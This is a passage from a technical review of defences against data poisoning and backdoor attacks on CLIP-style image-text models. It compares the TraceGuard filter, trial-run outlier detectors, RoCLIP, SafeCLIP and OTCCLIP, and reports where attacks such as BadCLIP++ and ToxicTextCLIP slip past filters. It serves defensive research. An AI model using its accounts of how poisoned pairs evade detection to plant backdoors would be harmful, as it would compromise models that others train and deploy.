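| 6 | car with patch | "yellow banana" | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The image neighbour of pair 5 is pair 1, and the caption neighbour of pair 1 is pair 2. In the other order, the caption neighbour of pair 5 is pair 6, and the image neighbour of pair 6 is pair 3. The two routes end at different pairs, so the disagreement is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. For each clean pair, both routes return to the start, so the disagreement is 0. The support gap is 0.6 for the poisoned pairs and 0 for the clean ones. Word frequency doesn't distinguish the poisoned pairs here, because "dog", "car" and "banana" each appear in a third of the captions.

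A CLIP-score filter would also catch these crude poisons. The neighbour features are meant for attacks in which each pair looks plausible by itself.

### Deciding how much to remove

Unusual but honest pairs can also have extreme values on one feature, so TraceGuard combines the six features into five rankings. One combines the two directions of neighbor support, and another uses neighbor disagreement alone. Two rankings take the higher of two percentile ranks, pairing erasure gain with frequency in one case and with the support gap in the other. The last uses the highest percentile rank a pair has on any feature. TraceGuard then counts how many of the five rankings place pair $i$ in their top 10%:

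$$a_i=\sum_{v=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\{r_v(i)\ge 1-\alpha\},\qquad \alpha=0.10$$

where $r_v(i)$ is the pair's percentile in ranking $v$. TraceGuard uses the ranking whose top pairs agree best with the other rankings to order the corpus. It considers removing the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on up to 70%, and for each share $p$ computes the contrast $c$, the average count inside the removed set minus the average outside it. Among the shares with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one that maximizes $p(c-2)$.

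Suppose that, in the toy corpus, deleting "banana" slightly raises image-to-text support for pairs 5 and 6, no deletion does so for the clean pairs, and tied pairs rank in the middle. With $\alpha$ set to one third because there are so few pairs, pairs 5 and 6 are at the top of all five rankings and have a count of 5, while the clean pairs have a count of 0. Removing the top third gives a score of $\tfrac13(5-2)=1$. Removing half would include a clean pair and lower the contrast to 3.33 and the score to 0.67, so TraceGuard would remove exactly the two poisons.

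TraceGuard then tries to improve the first selection. If a phrase recurs in the suspicious set but is otherwise rare, the method can form a new set from every caption in the corpus that contains the phrase. If no phrase qualifies, it looks for a sharp drop in the feature values near the top of a ranking and cuts there. It removes the qualifying alternative with the highest contrast, or the original selection if no alternative qualifies.

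Whether the defense works can depend on placing the cut at a drop in feature values. For BadCLIP++, an attack that optimizes its trigger to be hard to detect, the attack success rate after filtering was 3.2% with this cut and 88.4% without it.

### How the filters compare

Li and colleagues tested 19 attack configurations. On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. VDC removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones, while filtering by CLIP score removed 36.5% and 4.6%. Nine of the configurations fine-tune models that generate text, and two adapt attacks on image-only encoders. The other eight are closer to CLIP training, although one, the Text-Guided Backdoor, fine-tunes a retrieval model. The table gives the percentages of poisoned and clean pairs removed, in that order.

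| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4 / 4.6 | 98.4 / 31.0 | 100.0 / 4.5 |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0 / 4.8 | 32.0 / 31.0 | 100.0 / 4.8 |
| MM-Poison | 99.7 / 4.7 | 99.2 / 10.1 | 99.5 / 4.7 |
| BadCLIP | 97.7 / 3.6 | 94.9 / 31.0 | 99.2 / 3.6 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7 / 4.1 | 93.8 / 31.1 | 91.3 / 4.1 |
| C² Attack | 1.1 / 5.1 | 18.3 / 25.2 | 99.6 / 4.0 |
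| BadCLIP++ | 26.3 / 4.9 | 89.7 / 31.0 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1 / 4.8 | 74.7 / 65.5 | 100.0 / 5.3 |

On these eight rows, TraceGuard removes an average of 98.7% of poisons, compared with 75.1% for VDC and 65.6% for CLIP score. CLIP score is within about three percentage points of TraceGuard on the first five attacks, which include MM-Poison, the sheep-and-aeroplane type of attack described earlier. TraceGuard's advantage over CLIP score comes mostly from the last three attacks.

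One of the CLIP-score results is doubtful. In the main comparison, CLIP score caught 97.7% of the BadCLIP poisons at a false positive rate of 3.6%, but in a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that it caught only 2% at a false positive rate of 5%.

Filtering with TraceGuard stopped most of the attacks. Over three training runs with BadCLIP++, the average attack success rate was 88.7% without filtering and 4.2% with it. Removing the same number of random pairs left the rate at 88.8%. After filtering, the attack metric was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations. For the patch and targeted attacks, the measurements after training were probably made on very few test cases, since most of the reported changes are multiples of 12.5 percentage points.

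The corpora were also small. Five of the eight rows in the table use 100,000 pairs from CC3M, and the largest corpus in the comparison has about 592,000 examples. At 100,000 examples, the measured stages took about 30 to 55 minutes in total on a machine with six H100 GPUs, and the time grew roughly in proportion to corpus size.

### Where TraceGuard fails

*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attacks CLIP through fluent captions. The TraceGuard filter removed 91.3% of its poisons, but the attack success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. A follow-up experiment showed that the remaining poisons kept the attack working. Removing only the poisons that TraceGuard had found left the success rate at 79.0%, while removing every poison cut it to 1.6%.

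TraceGuard's results for BadCLIP++ are inconsistent. It found every poisoned pair in the main comparison, where the removal figures imply a poison rate of about 0.3%. When Li and colleagues resampled the clean and poisoned pairs to vary the rate, TraceGuard found all the poisoned pairs at 20% but none at the four nonzero rates tested below 5%, even though it removed 10% of each corpus. The perfect result at 0.3% therefore seems to depend on the particular sample. Detection at low rates matters because the patch backdoors described earlier worked at a poison rate of 0.01%.

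The choice of frozen model also affects which attacks TraceGuard detects. With CLIP ResNet-50 in place of the default model, TraceGuard still found all the BadCLIP++ poisons but none from the C² Attack. With ViT-B/16, it found 1% of the BadCLIP++ poisons and almost all of the C² ones. Liang and colleagues had already reported that BadCLIP++ evaded three other data filters better than the attacks they compared it with.

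A filter can miss one attack when the corpus also contains others. Li's group included 300 patch-backdoor and 300 BadCLIP++ poisons among 100,000 pairs. TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poisons but fewer than 5% of the patch ones. When the group added two more attacks, TraceGuard found the patch poisons but missed nearly all the BadCLIP++ ones. TraceGuard removes only one set of suspicious pairs, which may not include poisons from every attack.

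Attackers who know how TraceGuard works can sometimes avoid it. TraceGuard still found every BadCLIP++ poison when the attacker varied only the target wording. Using four wordings and altering the images as well cut detection to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any defense from 87.4% to 8.1%. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, using two alternative wordings cut detection from 100% to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. This change did not weaken the attack itself on average, although its strength varied widely between the three training runs.

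TraceGuard also removes data when there is no attack. It discarded 5% of a clean CC3M sample, 5% of COCO's validation set, 10% of its training set and 20% of a mixture of sources. If no split has enough contrast, the procedure starts from the top 1%, so it always removes some data. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the CC3M pairs but less than 8% of the pairs from either part of COCO. A trainer who combines web data with curated datasets could therefore lose a much larger share of the web data than of the curated data, without removing any poisoned pairs.

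VDC, TraceGuard and CLIP-score filtering with a frozen model all work without training a model on the suspect data. Huang and colleagues instead do a trial training run on the data and look for poisoned pairs in the representations the model learns.

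## Finding poisoned pairs after a trial training run

Huang and colleagues propose a detector that uses a model the attack has already compromised. The trainer first trains an ordinary CLIP model on the whole suspect corpus, including the poisoned pairs, and never releases it. The trainer then passes every image through this trial model in random batches and scores each one by its distance from its nearest neighbours in the batch. Finally, the trainer removes the highest-scoring pairs and trains the real model on the rest.

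The score doesn't use captions, so a plausible caption is not enough to hide a poisoned pair. The trainer also doesn't need clean reference data or a guess about the trigger or target. But the score works only if the trial model has learned the backdoor, because a clean model embeds a street scene with a small patch among other street scenes.

### Why clustered poisons look isolated in a batch

Bansal and colleagues observed that triggered images form a tight cluster in a backdoored model. In a search through the whole corpus, each poisoned image would therefore have many close neighbours and look ordinary. In a random batch, it stands out because poisons are so rare that few of those neighbours are included.

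If 0.01% of a corpus is poisoned, a batch of 1,000 images contains 0.1 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image has about a one in ten chance of sharing its batch with another. Its nearest neighbours are nearly always clean images, which the backdoor has moved it away from. A clean photograph of a dog, by contrast, will usually share its batch with photographs of other animals.

Batches also reduce the computation the scan needs. Huang and colleagues downloaded 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs. Comparing each image with every other would require computing about 5 trillion distances, while comparing each image only with a batch of 1,000 requires 2.3 billion.

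The detector works only when a batch contains fewer poisoned images than the number of neighbours it examines, usually 16. At a poison rate of 10%, a batch of 1,000 would contain about 100 poisoned images, and the 16 nearest neighbours of each could all be poisoned too. Huang and colleagues found that the detector failed at this rate with 16 neighbours but worked with 256. The failure matters little for web data, since an attacker would have to poison 100 million pairs to reach 10% of a billion-pair corpus.

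### Measuring isolation

The simplest measure is the k-distance, written $k\text{-dist}(q)$, which is the distance from a point $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. It is large for isolated points, but also for honest images of subjects that are thinly represented everywhere. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing a point's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

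$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. A score near 1 means the area around the point is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours.

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and $k$ is 2. Four clean images lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Four more, of a rarer subject, lie at the corners of a distant square with sides of length 3. A poisoned image lies at (5,1), so its two nearest neighbours are (1,1), at distance 4, and (1,0), at distance 4.12.

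| Image | 2-distance | 2-distances of its neighbours | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the small square | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Corner of the large square | 3 | 3 and 3 | 1 |
| Lone poison | 4.12 | 1 and 1 | 4.12 |
| Same poison, with another at (5.2,1) | 4 | 4.2 and 1 | 2.48 |

The rare subject looks almost as suspicious as the lone poison by k-distance alone, but SLOF separates them clearly. In the last row, a single companion close by lowers the poison's SLOF score, and two would lower it to about 1.

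Huang and colleagues also use dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), a refinement by Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*. SLOF compares distances, but the question is really how densely the points are packed, and the relation between the two depends on dimension. If points spread evenly over a plane, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius takes in about a thousand times as many. DAO therefore raises each ratio to a power:

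$$\text{DAO}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\text{LID}}(o)}$$

The exponent is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how fast the number of points grows with distance from $o$. The detector estimates it from the distances between $o$ and its own neighbours:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(o)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{p\in NN_k(o)}\log\frac{\text{dist}(o,p)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{-1}$$

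With an exponent of 2, the lone poison in the example would score 17, and the clean images would stay at 1. Anderberg and colleagues found that DAO did significantly better than the original local outlier factor, SLOF and a plain nearest-neighbour score across more than 800 synthetic and real datasets. Their tests covered outliers in general, not backdoors.

### How well the detector works

Huang and colleagues tested ten attack settings on CC3M, using ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 image encoders. The settings included standard triggers, attacks that combine several triggers, and a photo filter called Nashville, which tints the whole picture.

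Detection was weaker for clean-label poisons, with the AUC falling to about 71% on ViT-B/16. That attack succeeded only 19% of the time even without a defense, so the trial model had hardly learned the trigger, which left little to distinguish the poisoned images from clean ones. A backdoor that the trial model has not learned is harmless in that model, but it could still do harm if the final model is bigger or trains for longer. Carlini and Terzis found that larger models learn backdoors more readily.

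Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, independently tested DAO on CC3M with a ResNet-50 encoder and a poison rate of 0.5%. Their table also includes Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a 2021 detector for supervised classifiers. Among the attacks they used, Trojan uses a patch optimized to activate particular neurons, ISSBA computes a separate invisible pattern for each image, and BadCLIP optimizes its trigger in CLIP's embedding space.

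| Attack | AUC of ABL | AUC of DAO | ASR without defense | ASR after DAO filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 57.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Blended | 60.1% | 84.5% | 100.0% | 0.6% |
| Trojan | 54.3% | 96.8% | 93.1% | 1.6% |
| ISSBA | 54.4% | 94.2% | 50.3% | 10.2% |
| Label-consistent | 58.6% | 82.7% | 83.6% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 56.1% | 95.6% | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| MM-Poison | 56.6% | 97.1% | 17.8% | 8.7% |
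| BadCLIP | 68.3% | 94.2% | 98.9% | 11.6% |
| SIG | 56.9% | 96.1% | 80.4% | 0.2% |
| Average | 58.1% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 3.7% |

The label-consistent (clean-label) attack is again the hardest to detect. The attack was strong here, so weak learning cannot explain this. Its poisoned images may be less isolated. Their captions already mention the target, so many of the images do show it and lie near clean images of it.

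Two of the AUC values for DAO conflict with its false positive rates. Chen and colleagues also report the false positive rate at which each detector catches every poison. For DAO on Blended, that rate is 3.3%, which implies an AUC of at least 96.7%, but the table gives 84.5%. The patch figures conflict in the same way. The success rates after filtering suggest that DAO performed as well as the false positive rates indicate, at least for these two attacks.

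Filtering with DAO lowered average clean accuracy from 58.9% to 56.1%. Models trained on CC3M from scratch reach only about 19%, so Chen's group evidently fine-tuned a released CLIP model. Their results are therefore better evidence for how the defense performs when fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset than when pretraining on one.

The comparison comes from the paper that introduced CASCADE, a rival detector that needs no trial run. CASCADE uses a pretrained captioning model to predict what each image's caption should be like, takes the 100 pairs whose real captions fit worst as a reference set of probable poisons, and then looks for other captions that resemble theirs. It averaged an AUC of 98.7%, against 92.9% for DAO, and was clearly better on label-consistent poisons (94.5%), though slightly worse on BadCLIP. It depends on poisoned captions being alike and on having enough of them to fill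 the reference set. The lowest poison rate in these tests was 0.3%, thirty times the rate Huang and colleagues used for their patch.

In Li and colleagues' TraceGuard comparison, Huang's detector did far worse, finding 7.4% of poisons on average and 4.8% of plain patch poisons. The TraceGuard paper does not state whether a model was first trained on the poisoned data. If the detector used a clean encoder, one would expect a result near chance, because the poisoned images' embeddings would never have moved.

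### How much data to remove

A score only ranks the images, and the trainer still has to choose a cut-off without knowing the poison rate. Huang and colleagues removed the top 10% and trained again. With 2.3 million pairs and a poison rate of 0.01%, this discards 230,000 pairs to remove about 230 poisoned ones. The detector ranks images by how unusual they are, so the clean pairs lost tend to be unusual ones.

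A cut-off that removes more pairs is still easier to justify than one that removes fewer, because a small fraction of the poisoned pairs can be enough for an attack to work. In Chen's tests at a 0.5% poison rate, DAO caught 94.1% of the ISSBA poisons. If the corpus contained all 3.3 million CC3M pairs, nearly 1,000 poisoned pairs remained, more than Carlini and Terzis needed for a working patch backdoor.

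Huang's group also ran a check on Conceptual 12M (CC12M), a web dataset about four times the size of CC3M but still only about a hundredth the size of a billion-pair corpus.

### Why detectors for supervised learning transfer poorly

ABL flags the examples whose loss falls fastest in the first epochs of training. In a supervised classifier, these examples are often poisoned, because the link between a trigger and a label is easier to learn than the real features of an object. On CLIP data, ABL does little better than guessing, as the table shows.

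The contrastive loss is part of the reason. CLIP's loss on a pair depends on the other pairs in the batch, whereas a classifier's loss on an image depends only on that image and its label. A poisoned pair captioned "a photo of a banana" has a higher loss when the batch contains another banana caption. A clean pair with a distinctive caption can have a low loss early on, because no other caption in the batch is similar. Web data also contains many duplicates, which a model learns quickly even when they are clean.

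Cognitive Distillation, which Huang, Ma, Erfani and Bailey published in 2023, searches each image for the smallest part that keeps the model's output unchanged. In a backdoored classifier the trigger alone determines the output, so a poisoned image can be reduced to a few pixels while a clean one needs much more. Huang and colleagues found that this method, too, transfers poorly to CLIP. This is probably because CLIP outputs a vector of hundreds of numbers instead of one of a few labels. That vector still contains some information about the scene around the trigger, so the trigger alone may not reproduce it. Many clean web images, such as a logo on a white background, can also be reduced to a small region.

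SafeCLIP, a pretraining method with a built-in detector of its own, averaged an AUC of 70% in Chen's tests.

### The birthday cakes in CC3M

When Huang and colleagues scanned CC3M without planting any poisoned pairs, the detector flagged repeated pictures of a cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". Like planted poisons, these pictures are rare enough that they seldom appear together in a training batch.

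In *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues tested whether the repetition had created a backdoor in a public ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They used trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that makes the model behave as if a trigger were present. ImageNet has no birthday-cake category, so they added the cake caption as an extra class and put the recovered pattern on every validation image. The model assigned about 99% of these images to the cake class, compared with 92% for the group's own CC3M model.

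The group concludes that a widely used model contains an accidental backdoor. The evidence is suggestive but has gaps. The OpenCLIP model was trained on CC12M, but the scan that found the 798 cakes was of CC3M, so the explanation holds only if CC12M contains similar pairs. The pattern also resembles a cake, so a model that answers "birthday cake" may be recognizing it in the ordinary way. The group's control search started from random values instead of a cake picture, so the starting point alone could account for some of the difference between the two results.

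The scan also found placeholder images, which websites return when the original image is gone. These are still paired with the original images' captions, so one placeholder may appear with hundreds of unrelated captions. Removing them is useful, but because they also score high, a high score does not prove an attack.

### The cost of the trial run

Huang and colleagues report that their detector can clean CC3M within 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour. That figure excludes training the trial model the detector depends on, which took about 100 GPU-hours for each attack. The trainer then has to train the final model on the remaining 90% of the data, so the defense nearly doubles the compute needed for training.

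A developer who trains several models on the same corpus could scan it with an earlier model and avoid most of the trial training. Pairs added since then would still need a trial run, because the earlier model cannot have learned a backdoor from data it never trained on.

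## Contrastive pretraining that tolerates poisoned pairs

Filters have to find nearly every poisoned pair, because the few they miss can keep an attack working. Another approach leaves the pairs in the corpus and changes the training so that the model doesn't learn similar embeddings for a poisoned image and its false caption. RoCLIP replaces the caption in some epochs, SafeCLIP withholds the contrastive loss from pairs that match poorly, and OTCCLIP replaces captions after comparing parts of the image with individual words. All three assume that the attacker controls only the data and that the trainer can pass through the corpus dozens of times. That many passes may not be realistic for very large corpora.

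### RoCLIP: borrowing captions from a pool

Yang and colleagues based RoCLIP (2023) on CLIP's tendency to learn clean pairs faster than poisoned ones. Thousands of dog photos with dog captions push the weights in similar directions, so the embeddings of these images and captions soon become similar. If a street scene with a patch is captioned "a photo of a banana", few other pairs in the corpus reinforce that match. Early in training, the image's embedding is still closer to captions about streets than to captions about bananas.

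RoCLIP keeps a pool of recent caption embeddings, equal in number to about 2% of the pairs in the corpus. In every third epoch, it trains with the ordinary CLIP loss but replaces the caption embedding $T_j$ of each image $j$ with $T_{nn(j)}$, the pool embedding nearest to that image.

After each batch, its captions enter the pool and the oldest ones leave. RoCLIP usually matches a dog photo with another caption about dogs. It matches the patched street scene with a caption about streets, so training in that epoch pulls the image away from "banana". The other two epochs use the false caption again, so throughout training RoCLIP also randomly crops, flips, recolours and blurs images and swaps, deletes or replaces words.

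On one million pairs from CC3M, with a ResNet-50 encoder, RoCLIP cut the success of targeted poisoning from 15 of 16 images to 2, and that of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. A smaller experiment on 100,000 pairs separated the effects of the pool and the random alterations (augmentation):

| Training | Targeted poisoning ASR | Patch backdoor ASR | CIFAR-10 linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
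| Augmentation only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Augmentation alone almost completely stopped the patch backdoor and also made the model more accurate. The patch was in the top left corner, where a random crop often removes it, which probably helps explain the result. Triggers designed to survive augmentation are harder to stop this way. The pool helped mainly against targeted poisoning, and it lowered accuracy.

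RoCLIP loses more zero-shot accuracy when it exchanges captions more often. With an exchange every second epoch, it stopped all targeted attacks at poison rates up to 0.5%, while 12.5% of them succeeded at a rate of 1%. But its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 21.3%, compared with 30.1% for an exchange every third epoch and 34.9% for ordinary CLIP.

In their 2024 paper on SafeCLIP, Yang and colleagues trained the stronger version of RoCLIP on all of CC3M. Its zero-shot accuracy averaged 7.9% over ten test sets, compared with 17.6% for ordinary CLIP, and its accuracy on ImageNet was 5.8%, compared with 19.4%. Shorter training may explain some of this loss, since RoCLIP ran for 24 epochs and ordinary CLIP for 48. Training RoCLIP for longer would be risky, however, because the attacks then succeed more often.

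An attacker who knows about the pool could choose a target category that resembles the original image, so that the nearest caption might be the false one. Yang and colleagues tried eight such combinations, including cats with dogs and hammers with screwdrivers, and reported that RoCLIP still worked. They did not try images optimized to lie near captions of the target category.

### SafeCLIP: following one poisoned pair

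The same group had also tried simpler defenses, including dropping pairs with low similarity after the first epoch of training. Even when the researchers used their knowledge of the poisons to set the threshold, removing 75% of the poisoned pairs meant discarding 16% of the clean pairs at a poison rate of 0.005% and 98% at a rate of 0.1%. At the lower rate, attacks using the remaining poisoned pairs still succeeded 58% of the time. SafeCLIP is therefore designed to separate clean and poisoned pairs before the ordinary loss makes the poisoned ones look normal.

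It works in four steps, which the patched street scene with the banana caption can illustrate.

1. **Training each encoder alone.** For five epochs, the image encoder learns to give an image and an altered copy of it similar embeddings, and the text encoder does the same with captions. The street scene moves towards other street scenes and its caption towards other captions about bananas. Nothing yet connects the two.
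2. **One slow pass over the pairs.** SafeCLIP applies the CLIP loss to the whole corpus once, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. Large groups of similar pairs, such as street scenes with street captions, become noticeably more alike. The few poisoned pairs barely change.
3. **Splitting the corpus.** SafeCLIP computes the cosine similarity of every pair and fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the distribution of similarities as the sum of two bell curves. A pair enters the safe set if its probability of belonging to the higher curve is above 0.9. All other pairs are risky.
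4. **Training the two sets differently.** The safe pairs receive the CLIP loss, with augmentation. The risky images and captions continue to train separately, as in the first step. After each epoch, SafeCLIP ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the corpus.

The loss for training one modality alone is

$$L_{\text{uni}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\langle NN(z_i),z_i^{+}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle NN(z_i),z_k^{+}\rangle/\tau)}$$

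Here $z_i$ is the embedding of one image or caption, $z_i^{+}$ is the embedding of its altered copy, and $NN(z_i)$ is the embedding nearest to $z_i$ in a random pool. The pool matters because every poisoned image contains the same patch, and an encoder that compared each image only with its own copy might group the images by that patch. The nearest neighbour of the street scene in a random pool will usually be a clean street scene. The loss in the fourth step adds the two parts:

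$$L_{\text{SafeCLIP}}=L_{\text{uni}}(D_{\text{risky}})+L_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{safe}})$$

To see how the split works, suppose that 70% of the pairs form a bell curve centred on a similarity of 0.1 and 30% form one centred on 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. These invented pairs would then be treated as follows:

| Pair | Similarity | Probability of the higher curve | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
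| Dog on a beach, "a dog on a beach" | 0.40 | 0.97 | safe |
| Dog on a beach, "our best holiday yet" | 0.30 | 0.66 | risky |
| Patched street scene, "a photo of a banana" | 0.05 | 0.001 | risky |

The second pair is harmless, but its vague caption keeps it out of the safe set. It may enter later as the set grows. The poisoned pair can do damage only if it also rises far enough in the ranking to enter the set.

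### How well SafeCLIP works

Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on CC3M with a ResNet-50 encoder and poison rates of 0.05% for targeted poisoning and the patch backdoor and 0.15% for the other attacks. SafeCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0% and that of the patch backdoor from 100% to 0%. The Blended trigger succeeded 0.3% of the time, and WaNet and the label-consistent attack never succeeded. SafeCLIP's weakest result was on Visual Genome, a much smaller dataset, where Blended succeeded 5% of the time. SafeCLIP also protected a ViT-B/32 encoder against targeted poisoning and the patch backdoor.

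Unlike RoCLIP, SafeCLIP did this without an overall loss of accuracy. Its average accuracy over ten test sets was 0.9 points higher than ordinary CLIP's in zero-shot classification and 0.5 points higher in linear probing, although zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 19.4% to 18.2%.

The initial safe set is small. It contained 6% of a 100,000-pair corpus, 11.4% of a one-million-pair corpus and 18% of all of CC3M. In the one-million-pair corpus, the poison rate was 0.05% overall and 0.000375% in the safe set. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 enlarged that safe set to 45% of the corpus but made its poison rate 17 times higher. Raising the threshold to 0.95 removed every poisoned pair but kept only 5.8% of the one million pairs, 0.7% of COCO and none of Visual Genome.

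SafeCLIP's safe set grows by one percentage point per epoch, so a 48-epoch run on one million pairs ends with a little over half of them in the set. The rest never receive the CLIP loss at full strength. Yang and colleagues report that in a 64-epoch run, the set reached 80% of the corpus and ImageNet accuracy rose from 9.9% to 12.6%, while both attacks they tested still failed. The extra epochs therefore recovered some of the value of the data set aside.

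The number of slow passes needs the most careful tuning. With none, 12.3% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set, because the image and text embeddings had not yet been aligned. One pass lowered this to 0.09%, but a second raised it to 6.8%, presumably because the model had begun to learn the false captions. The learning rate mattered less, and targeted poisoning failed at all three rates tested, even one ten times the default. Five epochs of separate training also filtered better than one epoch, which let through 1% of the poisoned pairs.

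Later in training, the risky pairs still need a separate loss. Without it, targeted poisoning succeeded 12.5% of the time on each of three datasets. Removing the nearest-neighbour pool led to the same success rate on the one-million-pair dataset and 25% on COCO and Visual Genome.

Each SafeCLIP epoch was measured to take about as long as an ordinary CLIP epoch. Fitting the mixture adds 0.35 of an epoch once, and each update of the two sets adds 0.1. The reported total overhead of about 30% matches these figures for a 32-epoch run. The relative overhead would be higher in a shorter run, because it would still need six preparatory epochs.

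### Attacks designed for SafeCLIP

Separate training creates its own vulnerability. An attacker could add a trigger to images of the target category and leave their captions correct, hoping the image encoder learns to associate the trigger with that category. Yang and colleagues tried this on one million pairs at poison rates up to 0.15%. About 94.5% of the triggered images ended up in the risky set, and the attack failed in a linear probe. An attack using several triggers at once also failed on COCO.

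The group also considered an attack that uses a series of images blending gradually from one picture into another, but argued against it without running it. They did not test poisoned pairs optimized to score highly after the slow pass. An attacker who knows the training procedure, as the paper assumes, could train a substitute SafeCLIP model and use it to optimize such pairs.

SafeCLIP can also handle only a limited amount of poisoning. At a rate of 0.5%, it could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs after the warm-up, although a patch backdoor at that rate still failed on COCO. This probably explains part of the mediocre detection score that Chen and colleagues measured for SafeCLIP at the same rate.

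### Matching image regions with words

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP reduce each image and each caption to one vector. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that this hides the small inconsistencies that could expose a poisoned pair. Their method, OTCCLIP, also takes captions from a pool, but selects them by comparing image regions with individual words.

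The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move goods from suppliers to customers. Suppose supplier $u$ has an amount $k_u$, customer $v$ needs an amount $q_v$, and moving one unit between them costs $C_{uv}$. The task is to choose the shipments $T_{uv}$ that minimize the total cost:

$$\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}C_{uv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_v T_{uv}=k_u,\quad\sum_u T_{uv}=q_v$$

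In OTCCLIP, the suppliers are image regions, the customers are words, and the cost is 1 minus the similarity between a region and a word. Take an image with two regions, a dog and some sand, and a caption with two words, each holding half of the total amount:

| | "dog" | "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog region | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sand region | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The lowest-cost plan matches the dog region to "dog" and the sand region to "beach", for a total cost of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. If matching any region to either word of "yellow banana" cost 0.8, that caption's total cost would be 0.8, and OTCCLIP would select the first caption. Every region must be matched to the caption's words, so one good match cannot make up for an image that is otherwise unrelated to the caption. OTCCLIP adds an entropy term to the cost so that it can quickly approximate the best plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows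 and columns of $T$.

According to its pseudocode, OTCCLIP exchanges captions every second epoch. Its loss has three parts:

$$L=L_c+2L_{IM}+0.4\,L_{SM}$$

$L_c$ is the CLIP loss on the current pairs, and $L_{IM}$ is their transport cost, so training also aligns regions with words. $L_{SM}$, which applies only in the exchange epochs, is the cost of transporting an image's regions to themselves and a caption's words to themselves. Without the entropy term, this cost would always be zero because every region and word could stay where it is. Dropping $L_{SM}$ changed accuracy only slightly. Replacing the transport matching with ordinary CLIP matching hurt more, raising the success rate of targeted poisoning from 0% to 12.5% and lowering zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.9% to 36.5%.

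On one million CC3M pairs with a ResNet-50 encoder, Zhang and colleagues report these attack success rates at a poison rate of 0.5%:

| Attack | CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.8% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Patch | 93.3% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Label-consistent | 71.0% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | 99.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 97.4% | 26.3% | 3.4% | 0% |

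The gap between SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP was widest on COCO, where 5% of the pairs carried a backdoor. The Blended attack succeeded 36.7% of the time against SafeCLIP and never against OTCCLIP. These poisoning rates are very high, at or above the rate where SafeCLIP's developers say its separation fails. The paper is inconsistent about the rate for targeted poisoning, giving it as both 0.05% and 0.5%.

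OTCCLIP had the highest average zero-shot classification accuracy of the methods compared, at 13.1%, against 11.7% for SafeCLIP and 10.4% for ordinary CLIP. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the CLIP and RoCLIP results are identical to those in the RoCLIP paper, which used 24 epochs of training, while OTCCLIP was trained for 32. The RoCLIP figures also come from the version that exchanges captions every third epoch. If Zhang's group attacked that version too, this could explain why they found a 56% success rate for targeted poisoning, while Yang and colleagues reported 0% when captions were exchanged every second epoch.

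Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that optimized a trigger patch over 100 steps to lower the transport cost between the poisoned image and its false caption. The attack never succeeded on COCO or Visual Genome. They did not report this test on the million web pairs.

*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) describes a related method that tries to keep the model from attending to the trigger. A language model lists visual details that a caption implies, such as paws or fur for a dog. Training then penalizes attention to image regions that match none of these details and gives less weight to pairs that match them poorly. On COCO, the share of patched images whose top retrieved caption was a target caption fell from 90.7% to 0.9%. However, the image encoder had already been trained on labelled ImageNet images, and the experiments used only COCO and Flickr30k, whose captions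 describe their images well. Ishmam and Thomas expect the method to work less well for charts and abstract text, which are common on the web.

### Does SafeCLIP waste too much clean data?

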